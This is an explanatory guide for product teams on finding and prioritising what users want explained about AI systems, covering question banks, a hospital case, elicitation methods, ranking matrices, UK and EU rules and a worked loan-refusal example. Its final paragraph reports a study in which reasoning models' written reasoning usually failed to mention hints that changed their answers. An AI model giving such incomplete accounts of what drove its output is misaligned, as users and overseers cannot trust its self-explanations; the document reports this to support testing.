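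The bank's wording also caused problems. Three researchers coded the recordings independently and often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They advise a team to agree on what each question means for its own product before using the bank.

*Information That Matters* (2024) contains a separate question bank for novices like the phone customer, with questions drawn from people affected by algorithmic decisions. It shares several questions with the original bank, including where the training data came from and what mistakes the system is likely to make.

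### The question-driven design process

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) proposes a four-step procedure for using a list of questions. The researchers developed it in workshops with 11 designers, data scientists and XAI researchers, then revised it after showing it to ten more practitioners.

1. Collect questions. Designers settle with users what task the AI will do. They ask what users would want to know, why they want to know it and what a good answer would be like.
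2. Analyse the questions. Designers group similar questions and pick the groups to deal with first. Separately, they condense the users' reasons into a short list of requirements.
3. Match questions to techniques. Designers and AI engineers choose a way to answer each priority group.
4. Design, evaluate and revise. The team checks the design against the requirements, preferably with users, and changes the screen or the model where it falls short.

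The hospital case shows why the second step produces two lists. In 2020, a team at a technology company was working with a large hospital on a system to predict which patients were at risk of an adverse event, such as an unplanned admission. The model was a neural network trained mainly on Medicare claims.

The team interviewed nine clinicians (doctors and research nurses) for 45 to 60 minutes each. Four came from the company and five from the hospital. The first half of each interview was about the job: how the clinicians judged a patient's risk and what they did to prevent an admission. Next, the interviewers asked how an AI system might help. Once the clinicians had a concrete task in mind, the interviewers used these prompts to draw out questions:

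- For the system as a whole, "what do you want to understand about it? What questions would you ask?"
- For a single patient's risk score, "What questions would you want the AI to answer"?
- To finish, were there "any other questions the system should be able to answer" before the clinician would trust it?

They followed up with "Why would you be interested in asking these questions?" and "What should the AI tell you?"

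The interviews produced 54 questions, between three and 12 per person, and 37 excerpts in which clinicians discussed their intentions and expectations. The clinician who asked 12 questions had long experience of AI. She asked for a patient's main risk factors and what had worked for similar patients. When the interviewers asked what would make her comfortable with the system, she also wanted to know which algorithm it used and what kinds of patients were in the training data. She explained that clinicians are responsible for the outcome, so she needed to know when to rely on her own experience instead.

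All nine clinicians asked Why questions. Six asked how to reduce a patient's risk (a "How to be that" question), five asked about the training data, and four asked about performance. The team prioritized these four categories. The clinicians who asked about performance wanted to know which patients the system might work worse for, and none of them mentioned a standard measure such as accuracy. The designers also had to translate medical questions into these categories. For example, a clinician who wants to know whether the problem lies in the patient's history or social environment is asking a Why question.

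From the 37 excerpts, the team drew five requirements. The explanations should help a clinician to:

- discover things about a patient that aren't obvious;
- determine the most actionable next steps;
- decide whether a patient needs more of their time;
- assess how reliable a particular prediction is;
- feel more confident about using the system.

A clinician could have asked a Why question for any of the first four reasons, so nobody could have identified the requirements from the questions alone. The fifth requirement calls for caution because a persuasive screen could meet it even if the predictions were poor.

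The first design answered the Why questions with a chart that ranked the factors raising or lowering the patient's risk. A pop-up gave the source and size of the training data, the mix of patients and what was missing. Each prediction came with a confidence statement and an error bar. These were a substitute for a direct answer to what the clinicians had asked, because the engineers doubted that a general description of the system's weaknesses would be reliable or useful.

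To show how to reduce the risk, an algorithm picked the changes that would lower the prediction most. Its suggestions included past emergency visits, which no clinician can undo. The team noticed the problem when it checked the design against the second requirement. A designer also remembered a clinician who wanted plausible suggestions with reasonable costs and had said, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting things nobody can change. Medical experts helped the team link the remaining factors to actions. "Pneumonia risk" led to information about the vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" led to programmes for quitting.

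The first version technically answered the question, so a team with only a list of questions might have accepted it. Knowing the reasons behind the questions made the fault visible.

It isn't known whether the system improved anyone's care. The designers showed a prototype to the same clinicians and passed their feedback to the engineers, but the company kept the final system and the last round of research confidential. The clinicians' experience with AI also affected how many questions they asked and how varied the questions were. One person asked 12 of the 54 questions, which matters if a team sets its priorities by counting questions.

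### Other ways to ask

Interviews suited the hospital team, but a company with thousands of users may prefer a survey. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compared interviews, focus groups and a survey at a large German IT consultancy. The participants used the consultancy's web-based personnel software, so the study concerns explanations of software in general. In the version shown here, people first listed whatever they wanted explained, then saw a list of categories and could add more.

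| Method | People | Distinct needs | Needs per person | Needs per hour of everyone's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Interviews found the most needs for the time spent. The survey found more in total, but only 188 of the 895 people who started it gave usable answers. The two methods had just 25 needs in common, so Klünder recommends using both if there is time. More than a fifth of the survey answers repeated a need someone else had already given. She treats these repeats as redundancy, but a team deciding what to build first would want to know that 17 people had the same problem.

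The order of questions seems to matter too. Another nine interviewees saw the categories from the start and named an average of 11.7 needs each, compared with 14.8 for those who saw them later. With only nine people in each group, the difference could be chance. Still, asking people to list their needs before showing them the categories takes only a few minutes, and Liao and colleagues did the same at IBM.

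The number of needs a method finds is only a limited measure of how good the method is. Klünder's total includes requests for missing features, and by that measure a method that finds 100 trivial needs would beat one that finds only the three that cause most of the trouble.

Interviews and surveys work less well when the product doesn't exist yet. In 2019, Christine Wolf proposed explainability scenarios for this stage. Liao and colleagues describe them as a way to identify early in development what people might need to understand. A scenario is a short story about someone using the system. One for the expenses tool might be: "It is Thursday evening. Ana's €640 hotel claim is on hold and her rent is due on Monday. She opens the app on the train." Employees who read it can say what Ana would look for first, which is easier than answering a general question about explainability. *Scenario-Based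 Requirements Elicitation for User-Centric Explainable AI* applies the idea to fraud-detection experts who are about to start working with AI models.

A scenario can also influence what people ask. Ana's rent makes the delay seem urgent, and people may ask when she'll get her money because the story prompted them to. Using several scenarios makes it less likely that a single situation will drive the results. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a study of older adults and a household assistant, started with 50 short prompts and ended with eight scenarios, four of them routine reminders and four emergency alerts.

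Observation reveals needs that people forget by the time of an interview. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), researchers conducted interviews at a German home-care institution and also watched nursing staff at work, noting explanation needs as they came up during care. They also saw how staffing and shifts affected those needs. A nurse who has time for a long explanation during an interview may not have it while a patient is waiting.

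### When elicitation goes wrong

Practitioners often told Liao and colleagues that a project might not have enough access to users, especially early on or under a fast release schedule. The suggested workaround is to use the XAI Question Bank as a checklist. A few users can mark the questions that apply, or the team can do so alone. This takes perhaps an hour, but it finds only questions already on the list, so it would have missed all 11 of the art historians' new questions. A team can also read its support emails, help-desk queries and app reviews, which Klünder lists as sources of explanation needs. These are easy to collect, but they exist only for products already in use and leave out users who gave up without writing.

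If the team fills in the checklist alone, its designers have to guess what users want explained, and the IBM interviews and the hospital case suggest those guesses can be far off. IBM's designers recalled only three user questions about changing an input or getting a different result, and they didn't rank these categories highly. In the hospital, six of the nine clinicians asked how to reduce a patient's risk. The products were different, so this isn't a fair test of the designers. But a hospital team that followed the IBM designers' ranking might never have built the part of the screen with the vaccine link.

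The remedy is to watch a few people use the product or a prototype, as Sipos and colleagues did. Their sessions were short, but three researchers then coded the recordings over four rounds and discussed every disagreement. A product team can do a rougher version, with two colleagues noting each time a user hesitates or asks something. This version will miss some needs, and the notes will partly reflect what the colleagues expected to see.

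Users can also fail to mention a need because they've never seen an explanation that would meet it. Few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations in 2020, which may be why IBM's designers had heard so few requests for them. Teams can avoid this problem by showing users examples. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers mocked up explanations inside a real application and asked its users what they thought of them and how they intended to use them. According to Sipos and colleagues, users of all kinds wanted practical information that would help them work with the AI, while interest in the system's details came mostly from technical professionals.

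When shown mock-ups, people tend to accept whatever a researcher offers. Klünder describes a "why-not mentality" in which users who see no downside to an explanation always say that they need it. What people say they would want in an imagined situation can also differ from what they want in a real one. A team can force a choice by asking users which explanation they would keep if only one fitted on the screen. This gives a more accurate ranking, but it takes longer and requires several mock-ups.

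The product can also suggest questions to users. In a user study of an AI planning system, reported in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), people picked 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from the system's suggestions and wrote the rest. Suggestions help people who don't know what to ask, but a team that later counts the questions to learn what users want explained will partly be counting its own suggestions.

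### Chatbots and agents

Liao and colleagues warned in 2021 that users of systems other than standard prediction tools would ask questions that were not in the question bank. They had already seen this in a crime-analytics project where users set up their own models.

A chatbot's users ask follow-up questions. In the experiment for *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people put 1,946 queries (about 32 each) to a chatbot that explained an AI system's advice. After one kind of explanation, they tended to ask for a different kind. *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025), a study of older adults' preferences, likewise treats an explanation from an AI assistant as an exchange. An interviewer who stops at the user's first question will therefore miss much of what a chatbot has to explain. It helps to read out a plausible answer and ask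 what the user would say next.

A Why question also covers more, because the answer can depend on the conversation so far. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) describe a traveller who asks an assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He can't tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. The scenario is an illustration rather than a finding, but it suggests that users may want to know whether something they said earlier changed the answer, which users of a credit score had no reason to ask.

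In interviews for *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users were sharply divided over whether they liked seeing the model's reasoning.

Some users want to know whether a mistake was their own fault. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six blind and low-vision people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. When an app misidentified an object, participants often blamed their own photograph, because they couldn't tell whether the photograph was bad or the model was wrong. They also needed ways to check an answer. One scanned a tin's barcode and compared the result with the AI's description, and another took three or four photographs from different angles. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but sighted chatbot users may similarly wonder whether they phrased a request badly.

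Because an agent acts over many steps, users may have questions about more than the final result. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) studied agents that click and type on a person's behalf. They reviewed 11 such agents, drew up a list of design considerations and revised it with eight practitioners. Then 20 people booked holiday rentals or shopped online using what they believed was an agent but was actually controlled by a researcher. The tasks included ambiguous requests, errors and risky actions. The list has six items under explanation: where the agent is acting on the screen, what it is doing, why, what it will do next, its overall plan, and whether it is running, waiting or finished. The list also covers errors, risks and what the agent can access.

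The researchers were able to fit all the users' comments under the list's existing headings. This gives the list some support, but they had written the headings before hearing from users, as with the XAI Question Bank.

The examples in this table are invented, but they show how the findings on chatbots and agents change the bank's questions.

| Category | Scoring model | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
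| Data | What did it learn from? | Where does this sentence come from? | Which of my files and accounts can it open? |
| Output | What does the score mean? | What can I ask it to do? | What has it done so far, and is it waiting for me? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | How can I check this, and was the mistake mine? | Which step went wrong? |
| Why | Why did I get this score? | Did something I said earlier affect the answer? | Why did it take this step? |
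| What if | What if my income rose? | What if I asked in another way? | What happens if I approve this, and can I undo it? |

Of the chatbot questions, the one about sources has the best support, since most of the end-users Smith and colleagues surveyed wanted them. For agents, the right question depends on whether the user is watching. A user following each click may want to know the next one, while a user who has stepped away mainly needs to know when the agent has finished or is stuck. Sakib and colleagues point out that blind users may have no equivalent way to watch, so an early error can affect every later step. They recommend that an agent ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. They base this on their interviews and haven't tested it with an agent.

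To collect users' questions about an agent, a team can break the task into steps and ask for questions at each one, as Liao and colleagues advise for complex systems. It can also have a coworker play the agent, as Liang and colleagues did. Their sessions took 90 minutes per person, and someone has to prepare believable mistakes, but the team can learn what people ask when an agent is about to book the wrong flat before building the agent.

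## Deciding which explanations to build first

A team that has asked its users what they want explained usually has more questions than it can answer in one release. The nine clinicians in the hospital project asked 54 questions. Each answer takes developers' time, and one on the hospital screen also needed medical experts. Answers also take up screen space and, as the IBM practitioners warned, can interrupt the user's work.

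Teams also have to weigh explanations against the product's other features. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) describes a UX researcher whose team responded to a proposal for explanations with "what priority is this?" The team wanted to know whether explanations belonged in the minimum viable product, the smallest version worth releasing. The designers made their case by mocking up a few explanations and testing them with users. A team with a ranked list of explanations can discuss the priority of each one separately.

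### Counting, sorting and voting

The simplest method is to count the questions in each category and start with the largest category, as the hospital team did. The clinician who asked 12 questions asked four versions of Why, including "What are the main risk factors for this person?" She adds four to the Why category, but would add only one if the team counted people instead of questions. Liao and colleagues ranked the hospital's categories by number of questions but published the number of clinicians who asked questions in each one, so readers can't check whether both counts give the same order.

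In card sorting, which the Freeletics team used, users directly rank cards by importance. A card can remind someone of a need they wouldn't have mentioned unprompted. But the ranking doesn't show how much more important one card is than the next. A user may care a great deal about the top card and very little about the other five, or may have had trouble choosing between the top two. Users also can't factor in how much work it would take to build each explanation.

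A team vote includes the people who know how hard each explanation would be to build. Liao and colleagues suggest that the team vote on the question categories after hearing the user research. For a more formal version, they propose a prioritisation matrix of user value against feasibility, to pick out questions that are both important and fairly easy to answer. They warn that voters need some knowledge of XAI to judge feasibility. A designer who has never heard of counterfactual explanations may assume that "What would change the result?" is impossible to answer. It may work better to have engineers rate feasibility and the people who interviewed users rate value, then have the whole team discuss the result.

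### Matrices that include risk

Several teams in the study by Yildirim and colleagues had made their own matrices to assess ideas for AI features. The same ratings can also help teams decide which explanations to build first. The last column of this table applies each rating to an invented online lender that automatically refuses some loan applications.

| What the team rates | Possible use for a loan refusal |
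|---|---|
| Impact, feasibility and risk (a modified impact-effort matrix) | Put off an explanation that is quick to build but might send applicants to pay off the wrong debt. |
| Risk (high or low) and frequency of use (one-off or everyday) | Explain the refusal in full on the page, because few applicants will see enough refusals to learn how the system behaves. |
| Model performance, risk of errors and the user's familiarity with the system | Give the most explanation to first-time applicants whose cases the model is unsure about. |

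A design lead described the matrix in the last row. Performance covers the model's confidence and the quality of its data, and the risk of errors covers false positives and false negatives. They had worked on healthcare products where the risk was high, the model's confidence was low and users didn't know the system well. For these products, the team provided "lots of feedback, explanations and controls".

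Each rating gives a different reason to explain. When confidence is low, the answer is more likely to be wrong. When the risk is high, accepting a wrong answer does more harm. New users haven't used the system enough to know when to doubt it. One rating can also call for an explanation when another doesn't. For example, a radiologist who has used an imaging tool for years doesn't need an introduction to it, but does need to know when it can't read a scan reliably.

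The design lead's matrix helps a team decide how much explanation a feature needs, but not which question the explanation should answer. It is most useful for comparing parts of a product. If the lender's app also sorts a customer's spending into "groceries" and "travel", the team can probably leave that unexplained and spend the time explaining refusals. Yildirim and colleagues recorded these matrices in interviews and didn't test whether teams that used them made better choices.

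### What IBM's designers put first

A team without its own data can start from an existing ranking, such as the 2020 card sort by IBM practitioners. Liao and colleagues published the general pattern and the practitioners' reasons but no totals, so the ranking is approximate.

Practitioners often ranked the card about individual results (Why and Why not) first. Users of every product had asked such questions, typically after something unexpected. The Performance card repeatedly ranked last, especially for less critical decisions and for users with no background in AI. Practitioners thought that lay users would struggle to interpret an accuracy figure. They also worried that a system might do worse on real cases than in tests, and that users would be put off if their experience didn't match the published figure. Some believed that small differences in accuracy wouldn't change what users did,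 because they would have to check the output anyway.

The card about changing an input or getting a different result didn't rank high either, although some practitioners saw uses for it. One thought supply-chain managers might try different scenarios to see how each affected costs. Questions about training data and what the output is for came up mostly when people were starting to use a system. People who checked the model's quality, could adjust it or had a background in AI were the most interested in how the whole model works.

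The reasons behind a ranking are more useful to another team than the ranking itself. Liao and colleagues found that priorities varied with why the user wants an explanation, the stage of use, the type of algorithm or data, the decision at stake and who the user is. A team can therefore rank explanations separately for each stage of use. Someone about to apply for a loan may want to know which data the lender will look at, while someone who has just been refused will probably ask why.

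Teams should be most careful about copying the ranking for performance. The practitioners mainly objected to figures such as accuracy, but they still thought users should know a system's limitations. One said that doctors tolerate many false alarms because missing a tumour is so serious, and that it helps them to know which kind of mistake a system tends to make. The hospital clinicians also asked which patients the predictions might be worse for. A team that drops all performance explanations because accuracy figures are unpopular would leave out this information too.

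### Ranking interface principles

Once a team knows which questions to answer, it still has to decide how to use the space on the screen. Lei, He and Zeng (2024), in *What is the focus of XAI in UI design?*, ranked four principles for explanation interfaces:

- naturalness, which means explaining in full and logical sentences;
- responsiveness, which means starting with a short explanation and giving more on request;
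- flexibility, which means supporting a conclusion with several kinds of explanation;
- sensitivity, which means adapting to the user's situation and state of mind.

The researchers built a chat-style web prototype for each of the four principles. In each prototype, an AI system had diagnosed the user with coronary heart disease and explained why. Nineteen teachers and students, none of whom had used an explainable AI system before, tried the prototypes. They then rated them with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two things at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

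Participants first compared five standards in pairs: satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness, efficiency and understandability. They then compared the four principles under each standard, for a total of 40 comparisons per person. To turn the answers into weights, Lei and colleagues took the geometric mean of each item's comparisons and scaled the results to add up to 1. One participant, who rated trust at 5 against satisfaction and 3 against understandability, got weights of 0.44 for trust and 0.28 for understandability. The researchers excluded two rating tables that failed a consistency check, which detects contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

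A principle's overall weight is the sum of its weights under the five standards, each multiplied by the weight of that standard. Trust was the most important standard, with a weight of 0.2903, and efficiency was the least important, with a weight of 0.1433.

| Principle | Overall weight | Under trust | Under efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.3296 | 0.3576 | 0.1046 |
| Flexibility | 0.3014 | 0.3397 | 0.2763 |
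| Responsiveness | 0.2140 | 0.1955 | 0.2056 |
| Naturalness | 0.1549 | 0.1073 | 0.4135 |

Sensitivity's lead over flexibility is less secure than the published totals, given to four decimal places, suggest. Multiplying out the published average weights gives 0.324 for sensitivity and 0.322 for flexibility. (The published totals are probably averages of each participant's own result, which can give different figures.) With those average weights, raising efficiency from 0.14 to 0.16 and shrinking the others in proportion is enough to put flexibility first. Lei and colleagues expect efficiency to matter more in products that people use often, so the order could easily be different for a tool that someone opens 30 times a day.

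The sensitivity prototype also had a different story, in which a chatbot comforted a user who had recovered from heart disease and was anxious about its return. Participants may have liked the comfort more than the principle. Lei and colleagues note that a design can combine all four principles, but they tested each one separately and in only one use. Their results are therefore weak grounds for choosing one principle over another in a loan product.

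A team could use the same method for its own explanation needs. Four needs would take six comparisons per person, which is manageable, but the nine categories of the XAI Question Bank would take 36. A card sort is quicker and will often be precise enough.

### Starting from the effect on the person

Rankings based on what users ask for can miss things that users don't think to ask. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, recommend a method that starts from the decision and its effects. Their guidance distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale (why the system reached the decision), responsibility (who is accountable for it), data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The ICO's *Task 1* sets out how to choose between them:

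1. Put rationale and responsibility first, since most explanations will involve both.
2. Look at the sector and the use. Some sectors have their own standards for explanations, and people may already expect a certain kind.
3. Consider what the decision could do to the person. This affects both which other types to include and how detailed they should be.
4. Choose the remaining types, make them available and record the reasons for the choice.

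For software that filters job applications, the ICO adds a fairness explanation, because a model trained on past hiring may discriminate. For a system that helps radiologists find cancer, it adds a safety and performance explanation. Higher stakes also call for more detail. A system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer needs much less explanation than one that sorts patients in critical care.

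The ICO's order differs from the IBM ranking in two ways. IBM's designers ranked performance last, but the ICO makes it a priority in medicine whether or not patients ask about it. Responsibility is near the top of the ICO's list but isn't among the nine categories of the XAI Question Bank. A team that only counts questions by category could design a refusal screen without saying who made the decision or who can review it. The ICO allows teams to leave responsibility out of the first layer of an explanation, so a link to that information may be enough.

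The ICO admits that choosing priorities is "not an exact science", and its steps leave a lot to judgement. They don't include a way to compare a fairness explanation with a data explanation when there is time for only one, and they don't account for development cost. The method works best as a check on a ranking that a team has made some other way.

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, is still available, but teams should check its legal content against newer sources. The two organisations published it in May 2020 as best practice (ICO, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* guidance), and *Part 2* of the guidance states that it isn't a statutory code. By December 2025, it carried a notice that it was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. The Act's changes to the rules on automated decisions took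 effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions covers decisions about access to credit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making, including profiling*. It also advises against "overly-technical or complex explanations" of algorithms, as Inside Privacy reports in *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming.

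### Scoring the needs of loan applicants

Suppose the invented lender operates in the EU and its support staff have sorted a month of enquiries about refusals into four needs. The team rates how serious it would be to leave each need unmet, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the developers estimate how many weeks of work each need would take. Each need's score is its share of enquiries multiplied by its seriousness rating and divided by the weeks of work.

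| Need | Share of enquiries | Consequence | Weeks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| What data did you use? | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| What would change the outcome? | 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| How accurate is the system? | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |

The reason for the refusal is clearly the first explanation to build. It would score 0.45 even if the team lowered its consequence rating to 3 and the work took four weeks, whereas the question about data would reach only 0.40 with a consequence rating of 4.

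Second place is much less certain. If the developers can reuse part of the refusal screen and finish the third explanation in four weeks instead of five, its score rises to 0.31 and it overtakes the question about data. Software estimates are often wrong by more than a week. Lowering the consequence of the data question from 3 to 2 would lower its score to 0.20 and also put it behind the third explanation. The team should treat these two needs as tied and discuss them.

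The consequence ratings are also opinions. The formula treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2, though nobody has measured either. Someone who has been turned down for a loan might rate the same consequences differently from a product manager. Writing a sentence to justify each rating makes it easier to challenge, and asking a few applicants to rate the consequences would be better still.

Working down the list can also waste time when the release date is fixed. With eight weeks available, the team would build the first two explanations in four weeks, find that the third doesn't fit, and build the fourth instead, leaving three weeks unused. Building only the first and third would use all eight weeks and meet more of the need. Multiplying each explanation's share by its consequence and adding the results gives 3.65 for that pair, compared with 2.80 for the first, second and fourth. A team should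 therefore compare combinations that fit the schedule as well as individual scores.

The most serious weakness of this scoring method is that it can rank a rare need last even when the consequences are severe. Suppose that one enquiry in a hundred comes from an applicant whose credit file contains another person's debts, and that staff had counted these enquiries under data. A notice explaining how to report a mistaken identity would take a week to build. Even with the highest consequence rating, it scores 0.01 × 5 ÷ 1 = 0.05, half as much as the question about accuracy, and ranks last. Yet these applicants may be unable to borrow anywhere until somebody corrects the file, and those who never discover the mix-up won't appear in the enquiries at all. The team can address this by separately reviewing every need with a consequence rating of 5, whatever its score.

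### Keeping legal duties out of the score

A team should also list legal duties separately, with deadlines, and use scores only for the rest. Even with a consequence score of 5, a duty that few people ask about and that takes five weeks to meet would end up at the bottom.

Some EU duties already apply to the lender. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. It also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, which was the basis of the Dun & Bradstreet case. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive adds a right to a clear explanation when a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so the lender needs to check the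 national law in each country where it operates.

Other duties have been delayed. The EU's AI Act classes the assessment of loan applications as a high-risk use (Euronews, 2025). The main requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These requirements include making a system transparent enough for the companies using it to interpret its output.

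It is less clear whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet. It entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Cuatrecasas's list of postponed sections includes the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86 itself. The lender should ask a lawyer whether applicants can already rely on it.

Teams may also confuse explanation with labelling. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form, but this mark doesn't explain why an applicant was refused. For systems on the market before August 2026, the marking duty began on 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

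In the loan example, "Why did you refuse me?" and "What data did you use?" belong on the list of legal requirements. The lender doesn't necessarily have to put the answers on the refusal screen, because applicants can exercise their GDPR right to information by asking for it. The team can still use the scores to decide whether to build the answers into the product or send them by letter. "What would change the outcome?" may belong on the legal list too, because the Court of Justice suggested that describing the effect of a change in the data could be appropriate. If the lender's lawyer agrees that it does, only the question about accuracy is optional.

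## Choosing an explanation technique and an interface pattern

The lender's team knows it has to answer "Why did you refuse me?" and probably "What would change the outcome?" It still needs a technique to get the answers from the model and a design pattern to present them on the screen. It should choose the two together, because an interface with sliders only works if the technique can compute how moving a slider changes the outcome.

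### From question to technique

Liao and colleagues published a guide in 2021 that matches the nine question categories to kinds of answer and to techniques. They built it from survey papers, revised it with comments from five data scientists and XAI researchers, and focused on techniques available in existing toolkits.

| Question | What the answer shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How | The inputs or rules that matter most overall | Global feature importance |
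| Why | The inputs that did most to produce this result, or similar cases with the same result | SHAP, LIME |
| Why not | What kept this case from another result | Contrastive explanation method |
| How to be that | Changes that would alter the result | Counterfactual explanations |
| How to still be this | Ranges or rules within which the result stays the same | Anchors |
| What if | The result after a change the user picks | Partial dependence plot |
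| Performance | Accuracy, uncertainty and known weaknesses | Model card |
| Data | Source, size, coverage and gaps of the training data | Datasheet |
| Output | What the result covers and how to use it | FactSheet |

Software computes the answers in the first six rows. For the last three, somebody mostly has to write them.

Most of the computed techniques are post-hoc, meaning that separate software analyses a finished model and builds an explanation of it. A team can use them to explain a neural network that nobody can read, though the explanation involves some approximation. With a simple model, such as a regression or a small decision tree, engineers can read the explanation directly off the model. UXPA Magazine's *Explaining the Unexplainable* notes that some techniques work on any model and others on only one type. A designer should therefore ask early which type of model the product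 uses.

Liao and colleagues call the guide a suggestion, and their hospital team departed from it on Why questions. The guide suggests SHAP and LIME for these, but the engineers chose another feature-importance method because they could reuse code from an earlier project. That seems sensible, since the clinicians had asked for a patient's risk factors and any of these methods produces a ranked list. However, different methods can rank the same inputs differently, so it's worth comparing two of them on a few cases before building the chart.

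The hospital team also had fewer options because it had already picked a neural network for its performance, which left only post-hoc techniques. Liao and colleagues note that a project at an earlier stage could choose a simpler model that gives the explanation users want, even if it performs somewhat worse. A designer who joins after the engineers have trained the model doesn't have that option.

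The guide can also lead designers to an explanation that users don't want. One of the designers who tried out the patterns in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* had worked with clinicians who asked what evidence supported or contradicted an AI decision. He showed them feature attributions, but they preferred evidence from the medical literature. No technique in the table would have supplied that evidence, because it lies outside the model.

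### Four ways to explain one refusal

Suppose the lender uses a very simple model:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income (in thousands of euros) − 0.5 × debt ratio (in per cent)

The debt ratio is the share of income spent on debt payments, and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and a debt ratio of 36% scores 40 + 20 − 18 = 42, so the lender refuses the loan.

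A feature attribution has to compare the applicant with something, usually the average applicant. In this example, the average applicant has an income of €50,000, a ratio of 26% and a score of 52.

| | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 36 | 26 | −0.5 × (36 − 26) = −5 |
| Score | 42 | 52 | −10 |

For a model that adds up its inputs, SHAP gives these same contributions if it treats the inputs as independent. They correctly explain why the applicant scored ten points below average. But the applicant needs to reach 50, and the chart doesn't show how. Someone who reads "debt ratio: −5" might reasonably bring the ratio down to the average of 26% and apply again. The new score would be 47, so the lender would refuse again.

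The contributions also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the comparison is with the average *approved* applicant, who earns €60,000 and has a ratio of 20%, income contributes −10 and debt −8, so income now looks like the bigger problem. Both charts are accurate, and few applicants would think to ask which comparison the lender used.

A counterfactual explanation starts from the result the applicant wants. With income unchanged, a debt ratio of 20% gives 40 + 20 − 10 = 50, which is enough for approval. The applicant would have to cut debt payments from €14,400 a year to €8,000. An income of €56,000 with the same ratio as now would also reach 50, as would an income of €46,000 with a ratio of 26%, so someone has to choose which change to show. The 20% ratio is the useful one because most people can pay off a loan more easily than they can get a 40% raise.

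The €56,000 figure is also wrong for anyone whose debts stay the same. A higher income lowers the debt ratio, so with payments still at €14,400, an income of about €49,300 would be enough. A technique that changes one input and holds the others fixed overstates the raise needed by almost €7,000. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* warns of the same mistake with patients, whose heart rate often rises with their blood pressure.

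The lender could instead show examples, such as an approved applicant with the same income and a ratio of 19%. Examples are easy to understand, but the team has to define what counts as similar. An applicant with an income of €60,000 and a ratio of 56% also scores 42, but our applicant would probably see that person's situation as very different from their own. Real examples would expose other customers' finances, so the lender would have to invent examples and label them as invented.

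Model documentation describes the system as a whole. A page on the lender's site could state which years of customer records the model was trained on and which groups those records cover poorly. But the lender doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, because it never lent them the money. The documentation should include this limitation instead of an accuracy figure that covers only approved customers.

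*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) sorts failures into those that come from the system and those that come from the user, and argues that harm arises when several overlap. The lender's explanations could easily fail in both ways. The frozen debt ratio is an error in the technique, while the applicant who pays down to 26% has misread a correct chart. Testing the technique alone would catch only the frozen ratio.

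### Where the mapping stops working

The 2021 guide covers standard supervised models, which learn from labelled examples to return a prediction or recommendation. A chatbot's answer can depend on the whole conversation, on documents the system looked up and on instructions the user never sees. Software can score how much each word of the input influenced the answer, but several thousand words coloured by score won't explain much to a traveller who wants to know why the chatbot chose Lisbon.

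Counterfactuals are also hard to interpret, because the same request can produce a different answer the second time. Microsoft's *Copysmith* example, from October 2021, shows an AI writing tool with inputs and outputs side by side, so that people can change an input and see the effect. This is a good way to explore what the tool can do, but users would need several outputs for each version of the input to learn whether a particular word made the difference.

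A team can take the shortcut of having the model explain itself, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving reasoning models multiple-choice questions with added hints that pointed to one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old now, so a team shouldn't apply these percentages to a current product, but it shouldn't assume the problem has gone away without testing for it.

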